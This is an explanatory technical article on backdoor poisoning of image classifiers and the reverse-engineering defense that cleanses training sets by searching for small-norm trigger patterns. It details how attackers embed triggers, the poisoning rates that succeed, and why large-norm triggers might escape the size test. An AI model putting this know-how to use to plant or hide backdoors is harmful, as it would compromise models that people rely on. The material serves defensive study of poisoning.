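# Why training-set cleansing defenses that search for small-norm trigger patterns should fail on perceptible backdoors

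## Backdoor poisoning, visible and invisible triggers, and the task of cleansing a training set

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as a type of road sign or the name of an employee. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which learn to do this from a training set, a large collection of labeled example images. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small number of images to the training set that carry a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and a wrong label. A network trained on this set behaves normally on ordinary images but gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. Training set cleansing tries to find and remove the attacker's images before the final model is trained.

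Backdoor poisoning dates from 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed-limit signs if they had a particular sticker on them. Their attacker ran the whole training process. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed that an attacker can succeed without controlling training, by contributing a few images and knowing nothing about the model or the rest of the data. With about 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition set of some 600,000, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

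### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The attacker chooses one or more source classes, a target class and a trigger. The attacker then collects clean images from the source classes, embeds the trigger in each, labels them as the target class and adds them to the training data.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) give a typical case in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. In one attack, they took 500 pictures of cars, added a faint chessboard pattern and labeled the pictures as trucks. The trained network then classified 99.2% of test cars as trucks when the pattern was present. Its accuracy on clean test images was 92.1%, compared with 92.2% for a network trained without poisoned images.

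Ordinary training is enough to implant a backdoor. It pushes the network to predict the assigned label for every image in the training set, and because nearly all of the images are clean, accuracy on clean images stays high. To fit the poisoned images as well, the network has to associate the trigger with the target label, and a large network has enough spare capacity to do so.

The usual quality check, testing a model on held-out validation images, doesn't reveal a backdoor because none of the images contain the trigger that activates it. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10 with a small patch. Clean accuracy was 94.7% with and without the poison, and the attack succeeded every time.

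Other kinds of poisoning do show up in validation. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compared backdoors with random label flipping on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered a logistic regression model's accuracy by about seven points. Stamping a visible three-by-three-pixel white square on the same share of images and relabeling them lowered it by a quarter of a point, while the model assigned 98.8% of stamped test images to the target class. The drop was larger on a harder dataset of clothing images, where the heaviest backdoor poisoning lowered a linear model's accuracy by 3.3 points, perhaps because so simple a model has little capacity to spare. But a developer who saw a drop of that size would have no particular reason to suspect an attack.

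### Adding a pattern and replacing pixels

There are two main ways to put a trigger into an image. One is to add it. Write x for the clean image and v for the pattern, both as lists of color values between 0 and 1:

x′ = clip(x + v)

Clipping sets any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit. Digital images store color in steps of 1/255, and adding 3/255 to a value of 254/255 gives 1 after clipping, not 257/255. The attacker adds the same v, in the same position, to every poisoned image. Anyone who knows v can subtract it to recover the original image, except for the information lost to clipping.

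The alternative is to paste the trigger over the image. This takes a mask m, equal to 1 at the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 everywhere else:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · v

*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a perceptible backdoor with a tennis ball pasted into photographs of chihuahuas, which are then labeled as Abyssinian cats. The ball's position can vary between images so that it always looks plausible. Subtracting the ball cannot restore the original photograph, because the ball replaced the pixels under it. Each covered pixel changes by v − x, where v is the ball's pixel value and x is the original value, so no single added pattern reproduces the paste on every photograph.

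Blended triggers fall between visible and invisible ones. Chen and colleagues added α times the trigger to 1 − α times the original image. With α at 0.2, a pair of glasses blended onto training faces was hard to see, but at test time the attacker could wear real glasses. A trigger may therefore be obvious in use even though a defender cleansing the training set sees only a faint version of it.

### Visible is not the same as large

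Researchers usually measure a trigger's size with a norm, which turns a pattern into a single number. Suppose a pattern covers four entries (an entry is one color value of one pixel) and changes them by 3, −4, 0 and 0, in units of 1/255.

- The L0 norm counts the changed entries: 2.
- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 norm is the root of the summed squares: √(9 + 16) = 5.
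- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 4.

For real triggers, these measures disagree with one another and with how visible the triggers are to people. The table gives the sizes of three triggers from Xiang and colleagues and of the white square from Khan and Abusaqer. The sizes are calculated from the published descriptions, using color values from 0 to 1 and assuming that the chessboard is applied to all three color channels, no value is clipped, and the white square lands on a black background.

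| Trigger | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-wide chessboard, changes of 2/255 | 1,536 | 12.0 | 0.31 | 0.008 | Barely |
| Four pixels, one color value each, changed by about 88/255 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.69 | 0.35 | Hard to notice |
| Image-wide chessboard, changes of 9/255 | 1,536 | 54.2 | 1.38 | 0.035 | Yes, as a mesh |
| White square, 3 × 3 pixels, on black | 9 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Yes |

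Each of the four altered pixels changes a great deal, but their combined L2 norm is only half that of the strong chessboard. Under L-infinity the order reverses, and the four pixels measure ten times larger than a mesh that anyone can see. Under L1 the plainly visible white square is smaller than the chessboard that people barely notice. Tajalli and colleagues found the same disagreement across ten attacks, where small patches tended to score well under L1 and L2 but scored poorly under L-infinity.

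No choice of norm fixes this. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight shift or rotation of a picture is almost impossible for people to notice but has a large norm, because it changes nearly every pixel. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers on small image changes that fool classifiers and found that 27 used norms, half of them because other papers did. Based on its own experiments with human viewers, the study cautions against using norms to define a small change.

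Pasted objects are the simple case because they are usually both visible and large in norm. A ten-by-ten-pixel object whose color values differ from the background's by 0.3 has an L2 norm of about 5.2, roughly 17 times that of the faint chessboard. An object that matches its background would be an exception, but it would also make a poor trigger.

### What the defender has to work with

The cleansing defender is normally whoever trains the model. Xiang and colleagues assume that this defender holds the entire suspect training set and controls the training process. The defender can, for example, train a throwaway classifier on all the suspect data and study how it behaves. But the defender has no image that is guaranteed to be clean, and so no sample of normal behavior to compare the rest against. Discarding the whole set is impractical, and discarding images freely would leave too little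 to train on.

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an easier version of the cleansing problem. Its defender has the same access and control, but also has a small set of trusted images, 30 per class in the main tests. This is a modest requirement in many settings, but it changes the problem because the trusted images provide the baseline that Xiang and colleagues do without.

In post-training detection, the defender has received a finished model and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor. The defender can inspect the model's weights and has a few clean images, but has no access to the training set and cannot train a replacement. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, explains that the program concentrated on finished models because organizations often get them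 from vendors or public repositories, with little or no view of the training data. The program excluded the search for poisoned data.

The two defenders also need different information. A post-training defender can act on knowing only that the model is backdoored, by discarding it. If the target class is also known, the defender can instead keep the model and trust it only when it predicts some other class, as Xiang and colleagues describe in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors*. A cleansing defender must also identify each poisoned image.

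### Detecting an attack and finding its images

Four measures distinguish these tasks. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of source-class test images that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present. Attack detection is a single decision about whether the training set or model as a whole has been attacked and, if so, which class is the target. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned images that a cleansing defense finds and removes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean target-class images that it removes by mistake. In the car-and-truck attack, a TPR of 90% would leave 50 poisoned images among the trucks, and an FPR of 10% would remove 500 clean truck images.

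A correct verdict does not guarantee a high TPR. Xiang and colleagues showed this with the search objective of an earlier post-training detector, which requires only a small pattern that moves source-class images into the target class. They gave the search the true class pair, then removed every image that was no longer classified as the target class after they subtracted the resulting pattern. This found 96% of the poisoned images with an L-shaped trigger but none of those with the faint chessboard. The search had recovered only a patch of the chessboard. A patch is enough to activate the backdoor, and therefore to reveal the attack, but subtracting it leaves the rest of the trigger in the image.

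Activation clustering, an older cleansing defense that sorts images by the network's internal responses to them, failed to detect the same chessboard attack in the wider of the two networks that Xiang and colleagues tested. But when given the target class, it found 88.4% of the poisoned images and removed no clean ones. A defender who gets the target class wrong searches the wrong images, removing clean ones and leaving every poisoned one in place.

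A moderate TPR also doesn't show whether the backdoor still works, which can only be determined by retraining the network. In an attack with a small cross as its trigger, Xiang and colleagues used activation clustering to remove 83.2% of the poisoned images and then retrained the network, but the attack still succeeded 92.7% of the time. In an attack with four altered pixels, removing only 78.6% reduced the success rate to 5.5%.

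### The prediction

Xiang and colleagues proposed the reverse-engineering (RE) defense, which is meant to both detect backdoor attacks and cleanse the training set. For every pair of classes, it estimates a small pattern that moves most images of one class into the other. It reports an attack if one of these patterns is abnormally small, and it removes the images that lose their target label once the pattern is subtracted. Xiang and colleagues designed RE for imperceptible triggers. They wrote that detection and cleansing both depend on a search for a pattern with a small norm, so "we expect that RE will fail when the backdoor pattern is perceptible".

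They defined "perceptible" as having an overly large size or norm, which conflates two properties that the table above separates, visibility and norm. Their argument depends only on the norm. The defense doesn't measure what a person would notice, so a visible trigger with a small norm poses no special difficulty, and a large-norm trigger that nobody notices should be as troublesome as a tennis ball. The prediction is therefore that a defense that searches for small-norm patterns should miss large-norm ones.

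## How the defense estimates a trigger for each class pair

The RE defense first trains a throwaway classifier on all the suspect data, so that the classifier learns any backdoor the data contains. Xiang and colleagues point out that this classifier need not have the same architecture as the final model. The defender trains it without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping, flipping and rotating images. With augmentation, the classifier would also learn shifted and resized versions of the trigger, while the defense searches for a single pattern in a fixed position.

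The next step is pattern estimation. The defender doesn't know whether there was an attack or which classes it involved, so they run a separate search for every ordered pair of classes. K classes give K(K − 1) pairs, so CIFAR-10 requires 90 searches and a dataset with 100 classes requires 9,900. Each search assumes that the attacker used that pair and looks for a trigger that would fit.

### What the search looks for

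In the car-and-truck attack, adding the right pattern makes the classifier label cars as trucks, and subtracting it makes the classifier stop labeling the poisoned images as trucks. Xiang and colleagues also expect that no small pattern, when subtracted, changes the label of many genuine trucks. The defense depends on this because the defender can't tell genuine trucks from poisoned images in advance. If genuine trucks keep their label, the images that lose it are probably poisoned.

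To state this exactly, write f(x) for the label that the network gives to image x. Write Dₛ for the training images labeled as the source class s, and Dₜ for those labeled as the target class t. Two shares describe how well a pattern v does:

A(v) = the share of images x in Dₛ for which f(clip(x + v)) = t

S(v) = the share of images x in Dₜ for which f(clip(x − v)) ≠ t

The problem for each class pair is then:

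maximize S(v), subject to A(v) ≥ π and d(v) ≤ Δ

Here π is the share of source-class images that the pattern must move to the target class, 0.95 by default. The function d measures the pattern's size (Xiang and colleagues use the L2 norm), and Δ is an upper limit on that size.

When s and t are the attacker's classes, Dₛ contains no poisoned images, because those carry the target label. The search can therefore use thousands of clean source-class images, even though none has been verified as clean. Dₜ contains both clean and poisoned images. In the car-and-truck attack, it holds 5,000 genuine trucks and 500 poisoned cars, so a perfect pattern would raise S only to 500/5,500, or 9%. A higher value means that some genuine trucks are also losing the truck label.

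### From counting labels to following a gradient

Nobody knows the right value of Δ in advance. A and S are also hard to optimize because they count labels. Most tiny changes to a pattern don't change any labels, so the counts stay constant until an image's label changes, and then they jump. Where the counts are constant, their gradient is zero and can't guide the search.

Xiang and colleagues deal with Δ by leaving it out. They form a Lagrangian, the standard device for folding a constraint into the quantity to be maximized, but they fold in only the requirement on A:

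maximize S(v) + λ · A(v)

The weight λ, which defaults to 1, sets how much the addition goal counts relative to the subtraction goal. A full Lagrangian would also include a term penalizing the pattern's size.

They then replace the counts with log probabilities, which change smoothly. Let pₜ(x) be the probability that the network assigns to the target class for image x. The search tries to raise this function:

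J(v) = [average over Dₜ of log(1 − pₜ(clip(x − v)))] + λ · [average over Dₛ of log pₜ(clip(x + v))]

Neither average can exceed zero. If the network gives a car a truck probability of 1% after the search adds the pattern, that car contributes −4.6 to the second average, compared with −0.7 at 50% and −0.01 at 99%. In the first average, higher truck probabilities give lower values, so a truck-labeled picture that still has a truck probability of 99% after subtraction contributes −4.6.

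Xiang and colleagues say they use logarithms for smoothness, but the logarithms also keep the search from stalling. The derivative of a class probability p with respect to the network's raw score for that class is p(1 − p), which is almost zero for an image with a truck probability of 0.001. The derivative of log p is 1 − p, which is about a thousand times larger at that point.

An objective function that uses plain probabilities can also work. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) used one in the post-training detector from which RE developed, described in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. They also tried two variants, one of which ignored images already classified as the target class. Across three groups of 25 backdoored networks, the detector caught between 92% and 100% of the attacks in each group with all three functions. But detection only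 requires the pattern for a backdoored pair to be much smaller than the others, while cleansing subtracts the pattern itself and so depends more heavily on what the search recovers.

### The algorithm

For each class pair, the search runs as follows.

1. Set every entry of v to zero (a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries). Compute A(v), which at this point is the share of source-class images that the network already mistakes for the target class.
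2. If A(v) has reached π, go to step 5.
3. Compute the gradient of J at v, which is the direction in which J rises fastest, and move a little way along it: v ← v + δ · ∇J(v). The default step size δ is 0.0001.
4. Add the new v to all the source-class images, recompute A(v) and return to step 2.
5. Store v as the estimated pattern for this pair, along with its norm, which the size test will use.

To save time, step 3 uses a random batch of 256 images from each of the two classes and draws new batches on every pass. According to Xiang and colleagues, this also helps the search avoid poor local optima, patterns that no small change improves even though better ones exist. Step 4 uses every source-class image.

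On CIFAR-10 with the wider of the two networks, the defense took 2,775 seconds on average, not counting classifier training. Training a network without any defense took 3,060 seconds. The defense's running time grows with the square of the number of classes, and Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) report in *L-RED* that their earlier pair-by-pair detector takes several days on a dataset with 100 classes.

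Each step is the gradient multiplied by δ, so a steep gradient produces a long step. If δ is too large, the search goes well past the point where 95% of the source-class images are classified as the target class, making the pattern bigger than necessary, while too small a δ makes the search very slow. *L-RED*, a faster post-training detector, rescales the gradient so that every step has an L2 norm of δ. At the default δ, a pattern with a norm of 0.1 then takes at least 1,000 steps.

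*L-RED* also limits the number of steps, in case a search never reaches π. The earlier detector limited the pattern's norm for the same reason, though none of its searches hit the limit. The published RE algorithm has neither limit.

### Where the small norm comes from

The problem statement includes the limit Δ, but no step of the algorithm compares the pattern's norm with it, and J contains no penalty for size. The norm comes out small because the search starts from zero, grows the pattern in small steps, and stops at the first pattern that moves 95% of the source-class images to the target class.

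In their paper on the earlier detector, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that an explicit size constraint could yield a smaller pattern, but it would add another weight to tune. They found that stopping early was enough to produce much smaller patterns for backdoored class pairs than for other pairs.

There is some theory behind this in a simpler setting. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analyzed searches that start from zero and step downhill on a loss, which is equivalent to stepping uphill on its negative. One of their results covers any loss that is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth, provided the steps are small enough. Let u be any point, and suppose that the search stops as soon as its loss is no higher than the loss at u. If w is the point just before the final step, then:

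‖w − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖, and therefore ‖w‖ ≤ 2‖u‖

Since u can be the point with the smallest norm at that loss, the search ends at a point whose norm is at most about twice the minimum. Wu and colleagues also compared early stopping with an explicit L2 penalty of matching strength. The ratio of the two solutions' norms is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

These bounds don't carry over to RE, because a neural network's output is not a convex function of the pattern and RE stops on a count of labels instead of a value of J. But they make it plausible that the pattern stays small without an explicit limit on its size. The bounds are also specific to the L2 norm. The algorithm doesn't favor patterns that change only a few pixels, so a faint change to the whole image is as acceptable as a strong change to one corner.

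### A pattern that is just sufficient

The stopping rule depends only on A. The search ends once 95% of the source-class images are classified as the target class, however much of the trigger is still missing. The subtraction goal is part of J, so it influences the direction of every step, but the search never checks whether subtracting the pattern removes the target label from enough images.

In an experiment with the earlier detector, which had only the adding goal, the estimated trigger was much weaker than the real one. Xiang and colleagues trained 25 networks on data poisoned with a chessboard pattern whose L2 norm was 1.2, six times what a successful attack needed. With π set to 0.8, the search recovered a chessboard each time, but the average norm was only 0.101. The average for class pairs without a backdoor was 1.243.

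The search found a pattern with the right shape but about 8% of the trigger's strength. This was enough for the detector to catch all 25 attacks, but it would be of little use for cleansing. Subtracting the pattern from a poisoned image would leave about 92% of the trigger in place, roughly eleven times the strength that was enough to fool the network in the search.

RE's subtraction goal is meant to correct this by pulling the search toward the complete trigger. But the search may stop early if a small part of the trigger is enough to fool the network, and the larger the trigger, the more of it can remain unrecovered at that point. This is why RE is predicted to fail on large triggers.

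An estimated trigger can also be incomplete and still work. In an attack that altered four pixels, RE recovered only the topmost one. When Xiang and colleagues added this one-pixel pattern to clean test images, the network classified 99.0% of them as the target class, compared with 97.0% for the attacker's full trigger. The network had learned to rely on that pixel and made little use of the other three. The search can recover only what the network has learned, which may be just part of the pattern the attacker embedded.

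The defense recovered even the faint chessboard only roughly, though Xiang and colleagues count it among the accurate recoveries. They report a squared error of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel, which is large for a trigger this faint. Estimating no pattern at all would give an error of about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel, or 3 × 10⁻⁵ if the error is averaged over the three color values. The estimate therefore missed the trigger by about half or about four-fifths of the trigger's own L2 norm, depending on which measure they used. A rough estimate can still be good enough for a faint trigger, since subtracting this one exposed 94.8% of the poisoned images.

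### Choosing π and λ

If π is too low, the search finds small patterns even for ordinary class pairs, because moving a few images between classes is easy. The backdoored pair then no longer stands out. Its pattern is also likely to be a poor copy of the trigger, so subtracting it exposes few of the poisoned images. If π is too close to 1, the search keeps adjusting the pattern to move the last few images that are hard to move. This adds features to the pattern, and subtracting them causes genuine target-class images to be misclassified, which raises the FPR.

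Xiang and colleagues tested values of π from 0.82 to 0.98 on two attacks with three source classes each, one using the faint chessboard and the other a small cross. RE detected both attacks and identified the correct target class at every setting. The TPR for the chessboard fell slightly when π was below 0.86, and the FPR for both attacks rose slightly as π approached 1. They consider values from 0.86 to 0.96 reasonable.

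Detection alone works over a wider range of π. The earlier detector identified at least 80% of 25 networks with a four-pixel backdoor when π was between 0.4 and 0.9.

The weight λ controls a different trade-off, between fooling the network when the pattern is added and changing labels when it is subtracted. If λ is too low, the search concentrates on changing labels in the target class. More than 90% of the images there are genuine in the car-and-truck attack, so the search favors patterns that change the labels of genuine trucks. Such a pattern has to grow larger before the network classifies 95% of the cars as trucks, which can hide the attack from the size test, and subtracting it removes many clean images. If λ is too high, the subtraction goal hardly counts, so the pattern fools the network when added but may not change the labels of poisoned images when subtracted.

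On the same two attacks, Xiang and colleagues varied λ from 1/4 to 4. RE again detected both attacks every time. The FPR rose for both as λ fell. As λ rose, the TPR fell for the cross but stayed high for the chessboard, even at 4. They recommend keeping λ between 1/2 and 2. Both triggers were imperceptible, so the recommended ranges may not hold for strong triggers, where there is more of the pattern to recover by subtraction.

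### Searching without the subtraction goal

As λ goes to infinity, the subtraction goal drops out and RE's search becomes the same as the earlier detector's, except for the logarithms. The test described earlier covered six attacks, each with one source class and 500 poisoned images. In that test, the earlier detector's search worked for an L-shaped trigger but failed completely for the faint chessboard. The table compares the test's results, in percent, with those of the full RE defense on the same attacks.

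| Trigger | TPR, adding goal only | TPR, both goals | FPR, adding goal only | FPR, both goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-wide chessboard, changes of 2/255 | 0 | 94.8 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Image-wide grid of separate pixels, 3/255 | 63.0 | 97.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cross, 70/255 | 3.8 | 95.6 | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| Square in one color channel, 80/255 | 43.8 | 92.8 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Four pixels, one color value each, about 88/255 | 58.4 | 83.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
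| L shape, 70/255 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 0.8 | 10.8 |

The simpler search copied both the chessboard and the four-pixel trigger poorly. For the four-pixel trigger, it found the pixel that the network relied on but put it in the wrong place. It got both the shape and the position right only for the L.

For the chessboard, even a lightly weighted subtraction goal seems to be enough. The TPR was zero without the subtraction goal but stayed high at λ = 4, where the adding goal has four times as much weight. However, that test used an attack with three source classes instead of one.

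The subtraction goal also makes the defense wrongly remove more clean images. This was worthwhile in the chessboard attack, where the number of poisoned images found rose from none to 474 out of 500, while the defense removed about 260 more clean images out of 5,000. In the L attack, where the simpler search already worked, the defense found only 13 more poisoned images and removed about 500 more clean ones.

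## How the size of the estimated pattern reveals an attack

Pattern estimation returns a pattern for every class pair, whether or not the data is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the defender gets 90 patterns and must decide whether any of them reflects a real trigger. The size test compares their norms. It relies on the assumption that in a clean network, a single pattern that moves most images of one class to another must be large, while an attacked pair has a small one.

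### Why one pattern for many images is usually large

Write N(s, t) for the smallest L2 norm of any pattern that moves at least a share π of the images in class s to class t. For an attacked pair, the trigger v* is itself such a pattern, as long as it works on enough images. Therefore:

N(s, t) ≤ ‖v*‖

In the car-and-truck attack, the faint chessboard pattern has a norm of about 0.31, so some pattern of that size or smaller is enough to make the classifier label cars as trucks.

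The claim about clean pairs follows partly from logic. A pattern that works on a group of images also works on every smaller group within it, so the smallest norm can't fall as the group grows. How much it rises depends on the network, so that part needs evidence. A tiny change computed for one image is usually enough to change its label, but the same change may not change the label of another.

Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work on clean networks for this premise. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a search for a single pattern that changes the labels of most photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On one network, a pattern with an L2 norm of 2,000 (with color values from 0 to 255) changed the labels of about 85% of the images. The paper's figures imply that changing the label of a typical single image takes a norm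 of only about 50, assuming inputs of roughly 224 by 224 color pixels. The common pattern was therefore about 40 times larger, though the algorithm doesn't look for the smallest one possible.

However, the main finding of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues was that such patterns are surprisingly small. A norm of 2,000 is 4% of the norm of an average image, and people can hardly see the change. The researchers suggest that one pattern moves many images across class boundaries because those boundaries run in similar directions around different images.

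This doesn't refute the premise, because a universal perturbation succeeds if it causes any wrong label, and most images ended up in a few "dominant labels". An RE pattern has to move images from one particular class to a particular target class, which often won't be a dominant label. But if a clean network had a single dominant label, every class pair with that label as its target might have a small pattern, which would look like an attack with many source classes.

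Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, tested the premise on pairs of images. They used six clean two-class networks, each from a different dataset, and 50 random image pairs per network. For each pair, they estimated the smallest pattern that changed both labels, and the smallest pattern that changed each image's label separately. In most cases the joint pattern was larger than either separate pattern. This supports the premise only for the step from one image to two, whereas the size test relies on groups of thousands of images.

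The same paper measured how often a small pattern computed for one image works on others. In a CIFAR-10 network with one backdoor, the highest average share for any target class was 0.91, compared with 0 in a clean network. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 0.95 and 0.27, and for STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, they were 0.65 and 0.004. Each figure comes from a single network tested with one to three images per class, but the difference is large for all three datasets.

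An experiment in the RE paper allows a more direct comparison because it uses the same pattern in clean and poisoned networks. Xiang and colleagues used a clean network to design a trigger that pushes frogs toward the deer class, with its L2 norm capped at 0.5. The pattern moved only 20.5% of test frogs to deer on that network and 10.1% on a second clean network. After they poisoned the training set with 500 images carrying the pattern, the newly trained network classified 92.2% of frogs with the pattern as deer. A better search might find a more effective pattern of the same size for the clean networks, but it would have to raise the rate far above 20.5% to reach 95%.

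### From norms to a p-value

A fixed cutoff for the norm would be simpler than a statistical test. Xiang and colleagues found that such a cutoff could separate attacked classes from clean ones fairly well within a dataset, but the right value varied between datasets. Choosing the cutoff requires examples of clean networks. The review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) compares 25 attacked networks with 25 clean ones, using the largest reciprocal norm among the 90 class pairs in each network.

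A cleansing defender has no clean networks, so the size test compares class pairs within a single network. It has five steps.

1. For each class pair, compute the reciprocal of the estimated pattern's norm, r = 1/‖v‖. An abnormally small pattern then gives an abnormally large number.
2. Take each class c in turn as the suspected target. Set aside the K − 1 reciprocals of pairs that end in c, and fit a Gamma distribution to the other (K − 1)². The Gamma is a standard family of curves for positive quantities, usually with a longer tail on the right. Call its distribution function G_c, so that G_c(r) is the share of clean pairs expected to have a reciprocal of r or less.
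3. Find the largest reciprocal that was set aside, r_c. Compute the probability that the largest of K − 1 draws from the fitted distribution would be at least this big: p_c = 1 − G_c(r_c)^(K−1).
4. Take the smallest of these K values, p_min, and correct for having tested K classes: p = 1 − (1 − p_min)^K.
5. Report an attack if p is below 0.05. The target is the class that gave p_min, and the source is the class whose pair with that target has the largest reciprocal.

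If the defense raises an alarm, it uses the pattern for that source and target in the subtraction test. Otherwise it stops without removing anything, so a missed attack leaves every poisoned image in the training set.

Step 2 sets aside every pair that ends in the suspected target because an attack can have several source classes, each with its own small pattern. Even when an attack has only one source class, its trigger can also make the classifier assign images from other classes to the target class, an effect Xiang and colleagues call "collateral damage" in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors*. If the fit included the attacked pairs, their large reciprocals would stretch the right tail of the Gamma and make the attack look less unusual.

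### An example with ten classes

With ten classes, each fit uses 81 reciprocals and sets aside nine. Let G be the value of the fitted distribution function at the largest reciprocal for the most suspicious class. The p-value for that class is 1 − G⁹, and the correction for testing ten classes gives:

p = 1 − (G⁹)¹⁰ = 1 − G⁹⁰

An alarm requires G to exceed the 90th root of 0.95, which is about 0.9994.

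| G at the largest reciprocal | p-value for the class | Combined p-value | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.086 | 0.595 | No |
| 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.086 | No |
| 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.009 | Yes |

Even without an attack, there is an 8.6% chance that at least one of 90 pairs has a reciprocal larger than 99.9% of those expected from clean pairs. A reciprocal that large is therefore not enough for an alarm.

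In the earlier detector's experiment with strong chessboards, described in the previous section, the norms for clean pairs averaged 1.243, with a reported spread of ±0.321. If this spread is a standard deviation and the reciprocals of the norms follow a Gamma distribution exactly, the distribution has a shape parameter of about 17, and G passes 0.9994 at a reciprocal of about 1.69, or a norm of 0.59. In a similar network, a pattern would trigger the alarm if its norm were below this value, which is a little less than half the clean average.

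The test relies heavily on the Gamma assumption. Only about one clean pair in 1,750 should have a reciprocal above the alarm level, and 81 values are too few to estimate so small a rate directly, so it has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. With 43 classes, the required G rises to about 0.99997, and with 100 classes to about 0.999995. The fit then uses many more values, but still too few to avoid extrapolating.

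The formula also treats the reciprocals as independent, although they all come from one network and many of the searches share the same images. In practice, the false alarm rate was close to what the threshold implies. Xiang and colleagues applied RE to 24 networks of four designs trained on clean CIFAR-10 data and got one false alarm. They got none on clean versions of four other datasets, including CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. In their main tests on these datasets, RE detected every attack and identified the right target class. These tests covered 48 combinations of attack and network design on CIFAR-10 and one attack on each of the other datasets. The triggers were all meant to be imperceptible, apart from a small yellow square on the traffic signs that imitates a sticker.

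Some attacks were much easier to detect than others. In the tests with different values of π, the p-value for the faint chessboard was always below 10⁻³²³, too small for the computer to store. For the small cross, it rose as high as 0.018 (a G of about 0.9998), which is still low enough to count as an attack, but not by a wide margin.

### When clean pairs are a poor baseline

The size test assumes that all clean class pairs come from one population, but some classes resemble each other more than others. If a clean network often mistakes cats for dogs, a small pattern may be enough to make it classify most of the remaining cats as dogs. This can cause a false alarm. It can also hide a real attack on another class, because the reciprocal of the cat-to-dog pattern's size is large and stretches the tail of the fitted Gamma distribution.

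Xiang, Miller and Kesidis addressed this problem in *Revealing Backdoors, Post-Training, in DNN Classifiers via Novel Inference on Optimized Perturbations* (2019), which first described the earlier detector. They added a correction for classes that the network naturally confuses, but still listed very similar classes among the detector's limitations. The published RE algorithm has no such correction. It fits one distribution to all the reciprocals outside the suspected target class, regardless of how similar the classes are.

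The test also needs enough classes. Three classes provide only four values for each fit. Two classes leave a single reciprocal after the suspected target is set aside, which can't determine a Gamma distribution's two parameters. Xiang and colleagues developed their 2022 method partly for this reason. It examines each class separately and reports an attack if a small pattern computed for one image works, on average, on more than half of the others.

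That method also handles cases with several simultaneous attacks, which can distort the size test. If two attacks have different target classes, excluding the pairs for one target from the baseline still leaves the other target's small patterns in it, so each attack makes the other look less unusual.

### Why a large trigger should escape detection

RE should miss large triggers because of how its test uses the baseline. If the trigger is so large that the estimated pattern for the attacked pair is as big as those for clean pairs, the reciprocal of that pattern's size falls among the others, G is far from 0.9994, and the defense reports no attack.

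The strong chessboards in the 2019 experiment had an L2 norm of 1.2, almost the same as the clean average. If the search had recovered a complete trigger, the reciprocal of its norm would have been 0.83. This is close to the median of the Gamma distribution calculated above, with a G of about 0.5. The combined p-value would have been practically 1.

But the argument depends on a large trigger producing a large estimate, which the inequality N(s, t) ≤ ‖v*‖ doesn't support. The trigger's norm is only an upper limit on the norm of the smallest pattern that works. A small trigger therefore guarantees that a small pattern is sufficient, but one may also be sufficient when the trigger is large.

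The theory behind the 2022 method has the same gap. Xiang and colleagues prove that an attacked class gets the highest possible score if the trigger works on every image and is small enough. The proof doesn't cover large triggers, so the method may or may not fail on them.

### A large trigger with a small estimate

The 2019 experiment tests the missing step. A chessboard with an L2 norm of 1.2 changes each affected color value by about 8/255, if it covers a CIFAR-10 image in the same way as the chessboards in the RE paper. Xiang and colleagues describe a clear mesh at both 7/255 and 9/255, so the trigger was visible as well as large.

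Yet the estimated patterns had an average norm of only 0.101, with a spread of ±0.017. The reciprocal of that average is about 9.9, compared with 0.8 for a clean pair of average norm, so the attacks were easy to detect.

According to the 2019 paper, a much smaller pattern can still fool the network if it has enough of the trigger's features. The training images contain either all of the trigger or none of it, so training doesn't determine how much of the trigger is needed to change the label.

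Making the trigger stronger may make the backdoor respond to weaker patterns. According to Xiang and colleagues, the earlier work showed that networks learn a backdoor better when its trigger is larger. A successful attack needed a trigger norm of around 0.2, but the estimated patterns had only half that norm. Apparently, a pattern too weak to plant the backdoor could still activate it after a stronger trigger had planted it.

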